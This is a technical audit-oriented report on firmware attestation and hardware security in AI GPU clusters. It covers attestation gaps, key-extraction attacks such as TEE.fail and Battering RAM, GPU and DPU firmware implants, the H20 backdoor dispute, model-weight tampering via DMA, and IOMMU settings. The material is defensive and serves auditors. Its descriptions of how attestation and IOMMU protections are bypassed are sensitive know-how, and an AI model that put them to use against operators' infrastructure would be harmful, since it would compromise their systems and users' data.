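### What a valid report leaves open

A device can pass attestation and still be unsafe:

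| What the report can miss | What helps |
|---|---|
| Approved firmware with a known flaw | Withdrawing the reference values for old versions |
| A backdoor in firmware the vendor signed | Public firmware logs and independent source review |
| Code injected after the measurement | Run-time measurement, or a restart followed by a new report |
| Settings that nobody measured | Reading the settings separately |
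| A report relayed from another machine | A record of which device belongs in which server |
| A report forged with a stolen key | Revoking the device, and accepting only listed chips |

A signature on flawed firmware stays valid after the vendor releases a fix. Vendors can be slow to revoke old versions because customers still use them. BlackLotus's seller claimed that revocation was impossible because the flaw affected hundreds of bootloaders still in use. A cluster operator can reject old versions more easily because the nodes probably need only one or two approved bootloaders. If the operator deletes the old reference values from the verifier, any node that runs an old version will fail attestation, even if the vendor hasn't revoked that version.

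This doesn't help if an intruder uses a flaw in old firmware to report a newer version number. AMD tries to prevent that by tying its signing keys to the version. In simplified form, the chip starts with a secret seed for version 255 and hashes it once for each step down:

seed for version n − 1 = H(seed for version n)

Firmware at version 10 receives the seed for version 10. It can hash that seed to get the seed for version 9, but can't reverse the hash to get the seed for version 11. An intruder who controls version 10 therefore can't sign as version 11 unless they find the original seed.

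**Vendor-signed backdoors** pass all the checks described so far, because the reference value is the hash of the backdoored firmware. The Trusted Computing Group gives the example of a state that compels a cloud company to deploy a compromised build, which a hash alone does not protect against.

If verifiers accept only firmware listed in a public, append-only log, a vendor can't give one customer a special version without leaving a permanent public entry. This makes such a version harder to hide, but somebody still has to examine the firmware. Google publishes the firmware binaries for its confidential virtual machines but not their source code. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, notes that outsiders therefore have to reverse-engineer the firmware to learn what it does.

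Independent source review covers some of this gap. In the Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. programme, an approved security company reviews a vendor's firmware source code and publishes a short report with the hash of the version it examined. Many customers can rely on one review, but the vendor needs a new one when the firmware changes. A skilled developer may also be able to disguise a backdoor as an ordinary bug that the reviewers miss.

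**Changes after startup.** If an intruder exploits a BMC an hour after it starts and places code only in its memory, the BMC's boot measurements are still correct, and requesting them again returns the same values with a new signature. Repeated attestation does detect a restart into different firmware, as well as files that IMA has measured since the last report. It is also fast. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) cites about 550 milliseconds for a report from a physical TPM, so 576 servers would take a little over five minutes one after another.

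Some devices can remeasure their firmware on each request, and SPDM has a flag that shows whether a device does this. The new measurement is useful only if the component that takes it is separate from the firmware being measured, because an implant could otherwise supply the old hash. Restarting the device removes code that exists only in memory but doesn't fix the flaw that let the intruder in.

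**Unmeasured settings.** BMC accounts are one example of a setting that goes unmeasured. Another is ACPI tables, which the BIOS passes to the kernel to describe the hardware. These tables can contain small programs that the kernel runs. Researchers showed, in an attack called BadAML, that a malicious host could put its own code in the tables of a confidential virtual machine and gain access to the machine's private memory. Intel's firmware can measure the tables, but when the Ritual engineer wrote the essay, Google did not publish signed reference values for them, so customers had no official values to compare the measurements with.

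**Relayed reports** can pass a nonce check. An infected server forwards the verifier's challenge to a healthy server of the same model and returns the healthy server's answer, so the signature, nonce and measurements are all genuine. To detect this, the operator has to record each device's certificate when installing the device and check that the reply comes from the device being checked. The device can also sign the key of the encrypted connection along with its measurements, so that the connection has to end at the device that produced the report.

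### Attacks on the signing keys

In 2025, researchers showed that cheap hardware could break attestation for confidential computing, which encrypts a virtual machine's memory and lets customers check the machine remotely. In both of these attacks, someone puts a small circuit board called an interposer between a memory module and its slot:

| | TEE.fail | Battering RAM |
|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR5 | DDR4 |
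| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under €50 |
| What the interposer does | Records encrypted memory traffic | Makes two addresses lead to the same memory |
| Effect on Intel attestation | Extracts the key behind SGX and TDX reports | Extracts the key behind SGX reports |
| Effect on AMD attestation | None shown; extracts a program's signing key from a virtual machine | Forges SEV-SNP reports |

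Both attacks exploit a shortcut in the memory encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text until the key changes. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a dictionary of these encrypted values and used it to work out Intel's key from a single signing operation, on a machine with Intel's highest trust status, "UpToDate". With the key, they could sign reports for workloads that had no protection. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed as UpToDate. A verifier that checks measurements against reference values would reject that report, but a forger can just as easily insert the approved values.

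The Battering RAM interposer stays inactive during startup and changes memory addresses later. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026) says this defeats the firmware defences introduced after an earlier attack by some of the same researchers. De Meulemeester (2026) reports that the team could also place lasting backdoors in AMD's protected virtual machines.

In the TEE.fail attack, Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation report from a different computer as their own. They did not extract an AMD attestation key or a key from an NVIDIA GPU. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that TEE.fail defeats the protections of "all three chipmakers", including NVIDIA, but that claim needs some qualification for attestation.

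Intel and AMD both exclude physical attacks from what their products protect against. The encryption is in the processor, so a software update can't fix the weakness. KU Leuven, where some of the Battering RAM researchers work, says maintenance staff could carry out the Battering RAM attack without leaving a trace. The Ritual engineer argues that this would be hard to do unnoticed in a large cloud company's data centre, because someone has to get the equipment past guards and install it on a live server. A cluster in a shared building with less security would be easier to attack.

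An attacker can buy a server and extract its key, so guarding the cluster isn't enough. Keysight (2025) notes that the verifier can't tell whether a report was signed with a stolen key. But the vendor's certificate ties each key to one processor's ID, so the operator can list the IDs of its own processors and reject reports from any others.

Sakurai's system turns this list into a set of certificates that the operator signs. Checking a certificate adds about 5 milliseconds to an attestation. The operator can also revoke a machine's certificate immediately, without waiting for the chip maker. Intel now offers a similar system for its own processors. Neither system protects against an attacker who extracts a key from a server already on the list. Sakurai excludes that case by assuming that nobody can tamper with the operator's machines.

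That assumption concerns physical access, which a 2026 attack doesn't require. Shen and Qin extracted the original seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using software alone. They took control of old firmware, then exploited a flaw in how the chip protects the fuses that hold the seed. With the seed, an attacker can calculate the signing key for any firmware version, so AMD's chain of hashes no longer offers protection. Shen and Qin tested the attack on a server with an EPYC 7413, using its BMC to write the old firmware. An intruder who controls the host and BMC might therefore be able to extract the seed from a server inside the cluster, whose processor is on the operator's list.

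AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need for action because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. But version-specific keys were meant to keep a flaw in old firmware from affecting reports about new firmware. Until AMD offers a fix, an auditor should treat a Milan processor's report as weak evidence if an intruder could have controlled its host and BMC.

These attacks are less relevant to firmware reports from TPMs, network cards and GPUs. TEE.fail could reach Intel's key because the processor used it in main memory, while a separate security chip or a device with its own root of trust normally keeps its key inside. TPMs have had other flaws, such as TPM-Fail, which exposed signing keys without physical access. The borrowed NVIDIA report is a more immediate concern for GPU servers because an attacker can use one without extracting a GPU's key. A verifier has to establish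 that the GPU and the host processor are in the same machine, which separate valid reports from the two don't prove.

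## GPU firmware

A data-centre GPU contains several small control processors, which start the chip, manage its memory and check some of the commands it receives. Each runs its own firmware. While the GPU is working, its memory holds the model's weights and the users' data unencrypted, so an implant in this firmware might be able to read both.

NVIDIA publishes few details about these processors. Much of what outsiders know comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), for which researchers at IBM and Ohio State University monitored the traffic between NVIDIA's drivers and an H100 GPU, then compared it with NVIDIA's patents.

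### Where the firmware comes from

Three processors matter most to an auditor:

| Processor | Main job | Source of its firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts first and checks the GSP's firmware | Probably the flash chip on the GPU board |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Sets up the GPU and manages its resources | The driver package on the host |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Decrypts incoming data, wipes memory and probably signs attestation reports | Not publicly documented |

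NVIDIA signs the firmware. On boards with a separate security chip, that chip and the FSP's read-only code both check the FSP's firmware. The Linux driver then copies the GSP's firmware into ordinary memory and passes its location to the FSP. The FSP checks the signature on the first part of the GSP's firmware, and that part checks the rest before the GSP runs it. On Blackwell, the generation after the H100's Hopper, Gu and colleagues found signs that SEC2 can do the FSP's part.

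An intruder with root access can replace the firmware file in the driver package, but the GPU should reject any file that NVIDIA did not sign. An old signed version with a known flaw is a bigger risk. NVIDIA blocks some downgrades. According to its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, operators who have installed version 1.8.0 of the firmware for eight-GPU Hopper boards can't return to 1.7.1 or earlier.

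The auditor can hash the files in the driver package and compare them with a clean copy. This check takes little effort and finds altered files, but it doesn't show what the GSP is running. An intruder could have loaded a different file and then put the original back, or exploited a flaw in the firmware after it started.

The host can also read the GPU's control registers through a 16 MB window in its address space. Gu and colleagues read the whole window on an H100, four bytes at a time, which took 4,194,304 reads. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a value and 80.25% returned an error code. With confidential computing on, 99.78% returned zero and only 1,042 locations still returned a value.

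NVIDIA doesn't document most of these registers. An auditor could compare them across identical GPUs, but would struggle to tell whether a difference came from an implant or from something harmless, such as a temperature reading. The results also show that in normal mode, the host can inspect much more of the GPU, including its memory, but so can a kernel rootkit. Confidential computing blocks this access for both and provides a signed report instead.

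### AMD and Google

AMD's data-centre GPUs resemble NVIDIA's in this respect, but Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are harder to compare because Google does not publish most of the details.

| | NVIDIA | AMD | Google TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs the firmware | NVIDIA | AMD | Presumably Google |
| Where it comes from | Flash chip and driver package | Flash chip and driver package | Not public |
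| What the server's administrator can read | Version numbers, driver files, some registers | Version numbers, driver files, some registers | Cloud customers see only what Google exposes |
| Signed measurements for outsiders | Documented, in confidential-computing mode | Little public documentation | Little public documentation |

AMD publishes documentation for one of its controllers, the Micro Engine Scheduler, but does not allow modified firmware, according to *MOLE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2025). The documentation does not show what firmware a particular chip is running.

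Google designs the TPU, runs most of the data centres that use it and controls the software beneath the customer's virtual machine. It also puts its own Titan security chips on its servers and some peripherals. Public documents don't explain whether or how these chips check TPU firmware. A cloud customer who wants to audit a TPU therefore depends almost entirely on Google.

### How NVIDIA's attestation works

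NVIDIA's GPUs use SPDM, the same challenge protocol as many network cards. A verifier checks a GPU in five steps:

1. It collects five certificates. Two come from the GPU and three from the driver, including NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier replaces that one with its own copy, so a compromised driver can't supply a false root.
2. It checks the signatures and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates.
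3. It requests a signed report, which has 64 measurement records and the version numbers of the driver and the VBIOS (the firmware on the GPU's flash chip).
4. It downloads NVIDIA's reference files for those two versions and checks their signatures.
5. It compares the measurements with the reference values. If one does not match, the GPU fails.

As on chips that use Caliptra, altered firmware should end up with a different signing key.

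The verifier chooses which reference files to download based on the GPU's attestation report, so a GPU with old firmware can pass unless NVIDIA has revoked the reference files for that firmware or the operator rejects old versions.

The "driver" values in these files apparently cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the Linux driver module itself. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports loading a modified version of NVIDIA's Linux driver and still passing the check. A reply explains that the GPU's microcontrollers get some firmware from the flash chip and some through the driver. A rootkit in the Linux module could therefore pass GPU attestation, and the auditor needs another check to find it, such as module signing or a measurement of the virtual machine.

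NVIDIA's reference files also label measurements by number, with no description of what each one covers. If measurement 23 fails, the auditor knows that something changed but not what.

Some measurement mismatches are harmless. Certain Hopper GPUs can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel, which changes their measurements. NVIDIA warns that drivers older than r550.127.05 don't recognise this repair and may report a mismatch. An auditor who sees one should update the driver and repeat the test before treating the GPU as compromised. If the mismatch remains, memory repair is unlikely to be the cause.

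### Linking the GPU to the host processor

GPU attestation is part of confidential computing, which NVIDIA extends from the host processor to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a verifier that checks two reports together, one from the Intel processor about the virtual machine and one from the GPU. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connection only after both reports pass.

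Intel (2026) offers a service for verifying reports from the processor and the GPU together. Software in the virtual machine collects both reports and sends them to Intel, which checks the processor's report, forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA and returns a signed result covering both. Intel also accepts GPU reports alone but warns that these are not a complete solution, since the virtual machine has to establish trust in the GPU and control the data sent to it.

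The processor's report and the GPU's report are still separate evidence. Genuine, measured software in the virtual machine should refuse to use a GPU that it has not checked, but the TEE.fail attack showed that an intruder can forge the processor's report and borrow a real GPU's report. Intel's result includes each GPU's unique ID, which the operator can compare with a list of the GPUs in each server. This check detects a report borrowed from a GPU in another server, but not one from a GPU in the server the intruder is impersonating.

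Intel's result has one overall pass or fail for up to eight GPUs and a separate entry for each GPU. The auditor should read the separate entries, which also show the firmware versions and whether debugging is off.

Intel can run the GPU verifier locally, but it still gets the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. A cluster with no outside connection needs a local cache of that data, and the operator has to decide how old the cached data can get before a check fails.

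Support depends on the exact GPU, firmware, driver and mode:

- NVIDIA's *Attestation Examples* covers single and multiple GPUs for both Hopper and Blackwell. The multi-GPU mode on Hopper is called Protected PCIe.
- Intel has validated its service on the H100 and B200. Its client software also lists the H200 and B100.
- NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* includes a server with eight RTX Pro 6000 cards in confidential-computing mode.

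According to the same template, this mode does not support MIG or vGPU, NVIDIA's two ways of dividing one GPU among several users. Another NVIDIA template recommends testing failures as well as successes. For example, the operator should try a modified virtual machine image, expired reference data and a GPU with confidential computing off, each of which should fail. An auditor can ask for these test results, because a verifier that has only ever returned "pass" may not be checking anything.

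An implant on the host can still observe some GPU activity when confidential computing is on. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GSP but leaves most of the metadata readable. A malicious host can see when commands arrive and may be able to repeat, reorder or drop them. The signals that confirm a memory wipe are also unprotected, so the host could tamper with them. Gu and colleagues reported these findings to NVIDIA. They couldn't determine how well NVIDIA protects CUDA, the software most AI programs use to run on its GPUs, because much of it is closed source.

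### What an operator can check in normal mode

Many training clusters run Linux directly on the hardware, without confidential virtual machines. NVIDIA's standard attestation tools don't cover GPUs in that configuration, so the operator has weaker evidence about their firmware.

The operator can read firmware versions, hash the driver package and compare GPUs with one another. The GPU also runs its own signature checks at startup, but in normal mode the operator has no signed report showing that they worked. On some servers, the management controller may be able to request signed measurements directly from the GPU board. The operator should ask the server maker whether this works and where to get the reference values.

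If the server's processor supports confidential computing, the auditor could test GPUs between jobs. Gu and colleagues explain that the GPU can store its confidential-computing mode setting in a memory chip, and that it applies the setting at the next reset. The auditor would empty the node, switch the mode on, start a confidential virtual machine, request a report and switch the mode off.

This test would probably find altered firmware in the GPU's flash chip. It would not show what the GSP ran during the last job, because the reset clears that code and the virtual machine's driver then loads a fresh copy. An implant that exists only in the GSP's memory would disappear just before the test.

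### MOLE and unsigned firmware

The MOLE attack exploited the lack of firmware checks in Arm's Mali, a GPU design found mostly in phones and small computers. Mali has a microcontroller that schedules work, and the Linux driver loads that controller's firmware when the GPU starts.

Lu and colleagues put a recognisable test value into the firmware's startup code. The controller ran the altered code and wrote the value to ordinary memory, which showed that nothing had verified the firmware. The controller could also write to memory that was meant to be off limits to Linux. The researchers then showed that malicious firmware could wait for protected data to arrive decrypted and read it.

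The attack defeated several research systems that protect GPU data on Arm chips. These systems encrypt or isolate the data but don't check the controller's firmware. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey of such designs, notes that the Arm systems treat the GPU itself as trusted. Lu and colleagues point out that adding the firmware to the trusted code would make it much larger, since the firmware-related code is about 60,000 lines long and one of these protection systems has only about 5,000.

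*FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) gives MOLE's speed as more than 40 MB/s, fast enough for an intruder to copy a 4 GB model in under two minutes. The firmware could also change a model's answers.

Hasan proposes a defence called FAARM, in which code at the processor's highest privilege level checks the firmware's signature and version number, loads the firmware and locks the memory that contains it. The lock prevents Linux from replacing the firmware after the check. In Hasan's tests, FAARM blocked all 50 attempts to load altered firmware and all 50 to load outdated firmware. Checking the signature took 1.34 milliseconds on average, and the whole process took 1.56.

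However, Hasan ran these tests in Google Colab, an online programming service, using software to simulate the GPU, the secure processor mode and the intruder. The tests show that the logic works but give little evidence about real chips, where timing, memory locks and power failures could cause problems.

Hasan says that MOLE also affects cloud accelerators, but the evidence does not show that it affects the GPUs in most AI clusters. The H100 checks NVIDIA's signature before the GSP runs its firmware, and AMD's GPUs also reject modified firmware. An intruder would need a signing key, a flaw in the check or a flaw in approved firmware. However, the Linux driver supplies some of the firmware on all three companies' GPUs. A flaw in NVIDIA's or AMD's signature check would therefore be serious, because it could let a compromised host run modified firmware on the GPU's controller.

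### Checks that don't depend on the vendor's report

Researchers have tried to learn what a GPU is doing from its speed and behaviour. These methods could help where NVIDIA's attestation is unavailable or the auditor doesn't trust NVIDIA.

| | SAGE | ShadowScope | Timing and memory telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested or designed for | NVIDIA A100 | NVIDIA V100 and RTX 4060 | GPUs with tensor cores |
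| What it can detect | Altered code on the main cores | A program behaving differently from normal | Unexpected load on the GPU |
| Detection rate | Depends on a time limit | 95% to 100%, on average, for four attacks | None for implants |
| False alarms | Depend on a time limit | 2% to 9%, on average | Depend on a time limit |
| Overhead | Uses the GPU during the check | Measurable in software; 4.6% for a proposed hardware version | Uses the GPU during the check |

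**SAGE** (2023) makes the GPU calculate a checksum of its own code, starting from a random number that the verifier supplies. The calculation keeps the GPU's cores fully busy, so the extra work that altered code must do to produce the right answer makes the answer late. Suppose the calculation repeats a loop of 100 equally fast instructions and takes one second on a clean GPU. An implant that adds one instruction to the loop would add about 10 milliseconds, which the verifier can easily detect if normal variation is only a millisecond.

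Network delays would obscure this difference, so the verifier has to be close to the GPU. Gu and colleagues note that SAGE puts the verifier in SGX, a protected area of Intel's processors. The TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks showed that an intruder with physical access may be able to extract SGX's signing keys.

A firmware implant may also avoid the test by staying idle in the GSP while the main cores calculate the checksum, since it then adds no delay. Firmware that controls the GPU's clock could also run the chip 1% faster to hide the delay from the extra instruction. SAGE is therefore better suited to checking a program on the GPU than to checking the firmware beneath it.

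*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) monitors the GPU's performance counters, which record events such as memory reads and completed instructions. It first records programs running normally, then compares later runs with those recordings. Short marker programs run before and after each task to align the two recordings. A segment matches if its correlation with the original is above 0.8, and the system raises an alarm after four mismatches in a row.

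On the V100, ShadowScope detected 96% of buffer overflow attacks, with false alarms in 9% of normal runs. It detected 95% of attacks that skipped parts of a neural network, with 2% false alarms. On the RTX 4060, it detected almost all runs that included two kinds of memory attack, with 4% false alarms. Very short tasks were the hardest to monitor because the counters updated too slowly. False alarms reached 25% in one sorting program.

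Even the lower false-alarm rates would be a problem in a large cluster. With 4,608 GPUs (eight in each of 576 servers), a 4% rate would produce about 184 false alarms each time the auditor checked every GPU once.

More seriously, ShadowScope assumes that the counters are accurate. This is reasonable for the attacks it was designed to find, in which an ordinary user's program misbehaves. But an implant in the GPU's firmware might be able to change the counters, and *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) warns that a privileged host can also reset or forge them.

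**Timing and memory telemetry** does not rely on the counters. Monfared and colleagues send the GPU puzzles and time how long it takes to solve them. One puzzle needs many parallel guesses, another has to be solved one step at a time, and a third uses the tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in AI models. A fourth test checks whether data is in the GPU's own memory by measuring how fast the GPU can process it.

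For a guessing puzzle, suppose that one guess in a million is correct and the GPU makes two million guesses a second. It then needs half a second on average. The verifier might require at least 1.5 solutions a second, so it would accept any average up to

1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67 seconds

If another program is using half of the GPU, the average solving time rises to one second and the GPU fails the test. Individual solving times vary a lot, but an average over 100 rounds would normally be within about 0.05 seconds of the true value, which is accurate enough here.

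A program using 1% of the GPU would raise the average from 0.5 to 0.505 seconds. It would take 10,000 rounds, or about 83 minutes, just to reduce the typical error to the size of that difference. A dormant implant uses almost none of the GPU, so this method is unlikely to find it. The method is better suited to detecting a large undeclared training job, which is closer to what Monfared and colleagues intended.

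### Rowhammer on GPUs

Rowhammer is a weakness in memory chips that lets a program change bits in one row by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows, which causes electrical interference. *New GPUBreach Attack Enables Full CPU* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that University of Toronto researchers demonstrated it on an NVIDIA GPU in July 2025, in an attack called GPUHammer.

The later attack, GPUBreach, lets a program on the GPU gain root access to the host even with the IOMMU on, according to BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability that can lead to full system takeover* reports that this took less than 20 seconds on an RTX A6000, a workstation card. The attack also depends on a flaw in NVIDIA's driver, which the Toronto team confirmed on other NVIDIA GPUs and driver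 versions.

GPUBreach is a way to place an implant, not an implant itself. The bits it changes are in the GPU's working memory and should disappear when software rewrites that memory or the GPU loses power. GPU attestation would probably still pass, because the attack does not change the firmware. Any lasting evidence would be whatever the intruder installed on the host after gaining root access.

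The attack matters most where a provider lets customers run programs on a shared GPU but keeps control of the host, since a customer who rents a whole server usually has root access already. The auditor should check which cards the provider shares, whether their error-correcting memory is on and whether the driver is up to date. Error correction makes the attack harder but may not stop every combination of changed bits.

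The A6000 uses GDDR6 memory, while the H100 and B200 use high-bandwidth memory with a different design. The bit changes on the A6000 therefore don't show that GPUBreach would work on a typical training server. An intruder who found another way to corrupt GPU memory might still be able to use the driver flaw.

### The H20 dispute

The H20 is a less powerful Hopper GPU that NVIDIA designed for China to comply with American export controls. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after NVIDIA said it would resume sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips. It also said that American AI experts had described NVIDIA's location and remote-shutdown technology as mature.

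NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors for remote access or control. In early August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that NVIDIA's GPUs had no kill switches either, and argued that adding them would give hackers a weakness to exploit. A few days later, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster said that the H20 could be shut down remotely through a hardware backdoor.

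China does not appear to have published technical evidence for this claim, and a proposal to add tracking to future chips is not evidence that existing chips have it. Chinese officials nevertheless discouraged companies from buying the H20, and by late August NVIDIA had told some suppliers to stop work on it. In December 2025 NVIDIA said it had developed optional software that could help data-centre operators see where their GPUs were. Software that the customer chooses to install can therefore track location, which makes a hidden hardware feature less necessary but doesn't rule one out.

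Neither NVIDIA's attestation nor a comparison of many H20s can settle the dispute. If NVIDIA had added a backdoor itself, the reference values used in attestation would include it, and comparing chips could miss it because it could be in every one.

Network monitoring could test part of the claim. A GPU has no internet connection of its own, so a remote shutdown command would have to arrive through the host, a network card or the management controller. Investigators could put an H20 in an isolated server and record all traffic in and out. If the chip sent out its location, that would be strong evidence, but a lack of traffic wouldn't rule out a backdoor that needs a trigger, which could even be hidden in the data for an ordinary calculation.

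Reviewing the firmware's source code would be more useful if the reviewers could build it and get the same hash as the version NVIDIA signs. Otherwise, NVIDIA could show them different code from what it ships. Without NVIDIA's help, researchers can try to reverse-engineer the firmware in the driver package, but this is slow, and the package doesn't include the code built permanently into the chip.

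A backdoor in the circuits would be even harder to find. Investigators would have to take chips apart, image billions of transistors and compare them with a design that only NVIDIA has. This would destroy each chip they examined, so their findings would apply to other H20s only if all the chips were the same.

China could prove its claim by demonstrating a backdoor that independent laboratories could activate on H20s they bought themselves. NVIDIA has no equivalent way to prove that its chips have none. It could make a hidden feature less likely by opening its source code and chip design to reviewers, but they would still have to confirm that the chips on sale match what they reviewed.

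## Network cards and data processing units

GPU attestation does not cover the ConnectX network cards and BlueField DPUs in the same server. An implant in one of them would be outside Linux but in the path of everything Linux sends or receives through that device.

### Why a card is a good place to hide

A ConnectX card runs little besides its firmware, but a BlueField-3 is a complete computer. *Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs* (2026) describes it as a ConnectX-7 network card combined with an Arm processor. Each card in NVIDIA's list of tested platforms has 16 Arm cores, 32 GB of memory and its own BMC. According to *Disaggregated Memory with SmartNIC Offloading* (2024), the host and the DPU run separate Linux systems, so they behave like two machines on the network. Tools on the host can't inspect the card. A cluster of 576 DGX B300 servers with two BlueField cards each has 1,152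 of these extra Linux systems.

The card also handles each packet before the host does. *A Comprehensive Study on Optimizing Systems with Data Processing Units* (2023) explains that a switch inside the card uses a table of rules to send incoming packets either to the host or to the card's own processor. An intruder who controls that table could send a trigger packet to an implant on the card, and tcpdump on the host would not record it. The host's capture would also miss anything the card sends by itself, but a capture at the network switch would contain both the trigger packet and the card's own traffic.

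When the BMC shares the host's network port, Moore's slides show that the card sorts the BMC's packets by hardware address and virtual network. Altered card firmware could therefore also interfere with the management traffic.

An intruder's last advantage is direct memory access (DMA). *Characterizing Off-path SmartNIC for Accelerating Distributed Systems* (2022) found that the processor on a BlueField-2 can reach host memory by DMA without using the card's network hardware. Linux normally doesn't log such transfers.

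An intruder can try to reach a BlueField card from the host, through an internal link called RShim, or over the network, through the card's 1 Gb/s management port. The card has a restricted mode that limits what the host can do to it, and NVIDIA's newer guides call a similar arrangement zero-trust mode. An auditor should check that this mode is on, particularly where customers have root access to the host. An intruder could also exploit flaws in the card's software. Dell's *DSA-2026-119* (2026) gives a "high" rating to a group of flaws in ConnectX cards and in DOCA, NVIDIA's software kit for BlueField.

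### The BlueField-3 bootkit

A BlueField card checks its own software as it starts. NVIDIA says that permanent code in the chip compares a public key with a hash stored in fuses, and that each program then verifies the next before running it. Changes made while the card is running should not be able to bypass this chain. UEFI secure boot, which ordinary servers also use, comes near the end of the chain.

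Lyakhov and Michael, of the security company Eclypsium, demonstrated a way around UEFI secure boot on the BlueField-3 in *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, a talk at the 2026 CanSecWest conference. They used it to build what they call the first known DPU bootkit, then launched a DMA attack on the host from the card.

The talk's abstract omits the affected firmware versions and whether NVIDIA has fixed the flaw. It describes laboratory work and reports no victims. But it shows that an implant can start before the DPU's own Linux and could then falsify the output of any tool that runs on the card. Checking that the fuses are set would not reveal this bootkit if the bypass affects only the later UEFI stage.

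### Changing a model's answers from the card

In October 2026 Eclypsium showed CNN what an intruder could do with this kind of access. According to CNN's story, carried by Scripps News, the researchers remotely tampered with a model's weights on an NVIDIA computing platform, and the model then gave a far higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another demonstration, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user had no sign that anything had changed.

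The intruder generally needs to be on a network that can reach a DPU or a BMC, and the operator must have left certain security settings off. An NVIDIA spokesperson said that the company had found nothing in the scenarios that was new to the industry, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium replied that these protections work only if operators configure them properly.

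Two outside experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible. One, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as any other DMA attack. This supports both companies' positions, because a well-known kind of attack can still work on a badly configured cluster.

Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject, and its *Technical Blueprint Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026) advertises a product that checks firmware against 15 million known good images. The company does not appear to have published a technical report on the October demonstration, so other researchers can't easily repeat it. CNN's story leaves out the model's name, which settings were off and how many weights the researchers changed.

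It also doesn't say whether the altered weights were in the host's memory or the GPU's. Weights often pass through host memory while a model loads, then stay in GPU memory while it runs. The difference matters because the protection for host memory does not always cover traffic between a network card and a GPU, as the next part explains.

If an intruder changes weights only in memory, the model file on disk stays correct, and hashing the file won't reveal the change. The auditor has to compare the loaded weights with the originals. Suppose that someone has altered a million weights in a model with a trillion, or one in every million. The chance that a random sample of n weights includes at least one altered weight is

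1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

This reaches 95% at about three million weights, or only 3 MB at one byte each. If the intruder changed just 100 weights, the auditor would need about 30 billion, and it would be simpler to hash the whole model. Either way, the data has to reach the auditor by a route the implant does not control. Reloading the model from a clean file removes the altered weights but not the implant.

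### How the IOMMU should confine a card

The IOMMU is the main protection against DMA attacks on a normal server. When a driver sets up a card to write to memory, it requests a buffer from Linux. Linux gives the card an address for that buffer and adds an entry to the card's IOMMU table that links the address to a real page of memory. The IOMMU looks up every address the card uses. If the table has no entry for an address, the IOMMU blocks the request, and Linux can log a fault.

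The IOMMU's protection has limits even when it is fully on. The usual page is 4,096 bytes, so a buffer for a 1,500-byte packet may share its page with 2,596 bytes of other data, which the card can also read. To save time, Linux tends to wait a few milliseconds before removing old entries, and the card can still reach that memory in the meantime. The IOMMU also can't stop a card from altering or copying the traffic it carries.

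Operators often weaken the IOMMU because checking every address takes time, and GPU clusters move a lot of data between cards:

| Setting | Why operators use it | Effect on protection | How it appears on a running node |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOMMU off | BIOS default on some servers; avoids delays and compatibility problems | Any card may be able to reach all host memory | `/sys/kernel/iommu_groups` is empty |
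| Passthrough (`iommu=pt`) | Faster DMA for the host's own drivers | The IOMMU is on, but cards the host itself uses can reach nearly all host memory | The group's `type` file contains `identity` |
| PCIe access control (ACS) off | Lets network cards and GPUs exchange data directly through a PCIe switch | The IOMMU never checks that traffic | The `ACSCtl` line in `lspci -vvv` |
| Address translation services (ATS) on | Lets a card store translations and reuse them | The IOMMU accepts addresses that the card marks as already translated | The `ATSCtl` line in `lspci -vvv` |

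The first setting, a disabled IOMMU, is easy to leave in place by accident. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report on two attacks that changed bits in a GPU's memory to gain control of the host's memory. Both attacks need the IOMMU to be off, which the report describes as the default in BIOS settings.

Turning ACS off matters most for AI servers. It lets data pass directly between the GPU and the network card instead of through the host processor, which makes GPUDirect RDMA faster but also bypasses the IOMMU. A network card with altered firmware might therefore be able to reach model weights on a neighbouring GPU, even on a node where the IOMMU protects host memory correctly.

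An auditor should start with `/proc/cmdline`, which shows the settings that the administrator asked for when Linux started. The result can be different, so the next step is to read the mode for each network card and GPU:

`cat /sys/bus/pci/devices/<address>/iommu_group/type`

A result of `DMA` or `DMA-FQ` means the IOMMU is translating the card's addresses, and `identity` means passthrough. `DMA-FQ` delays removing old entries.

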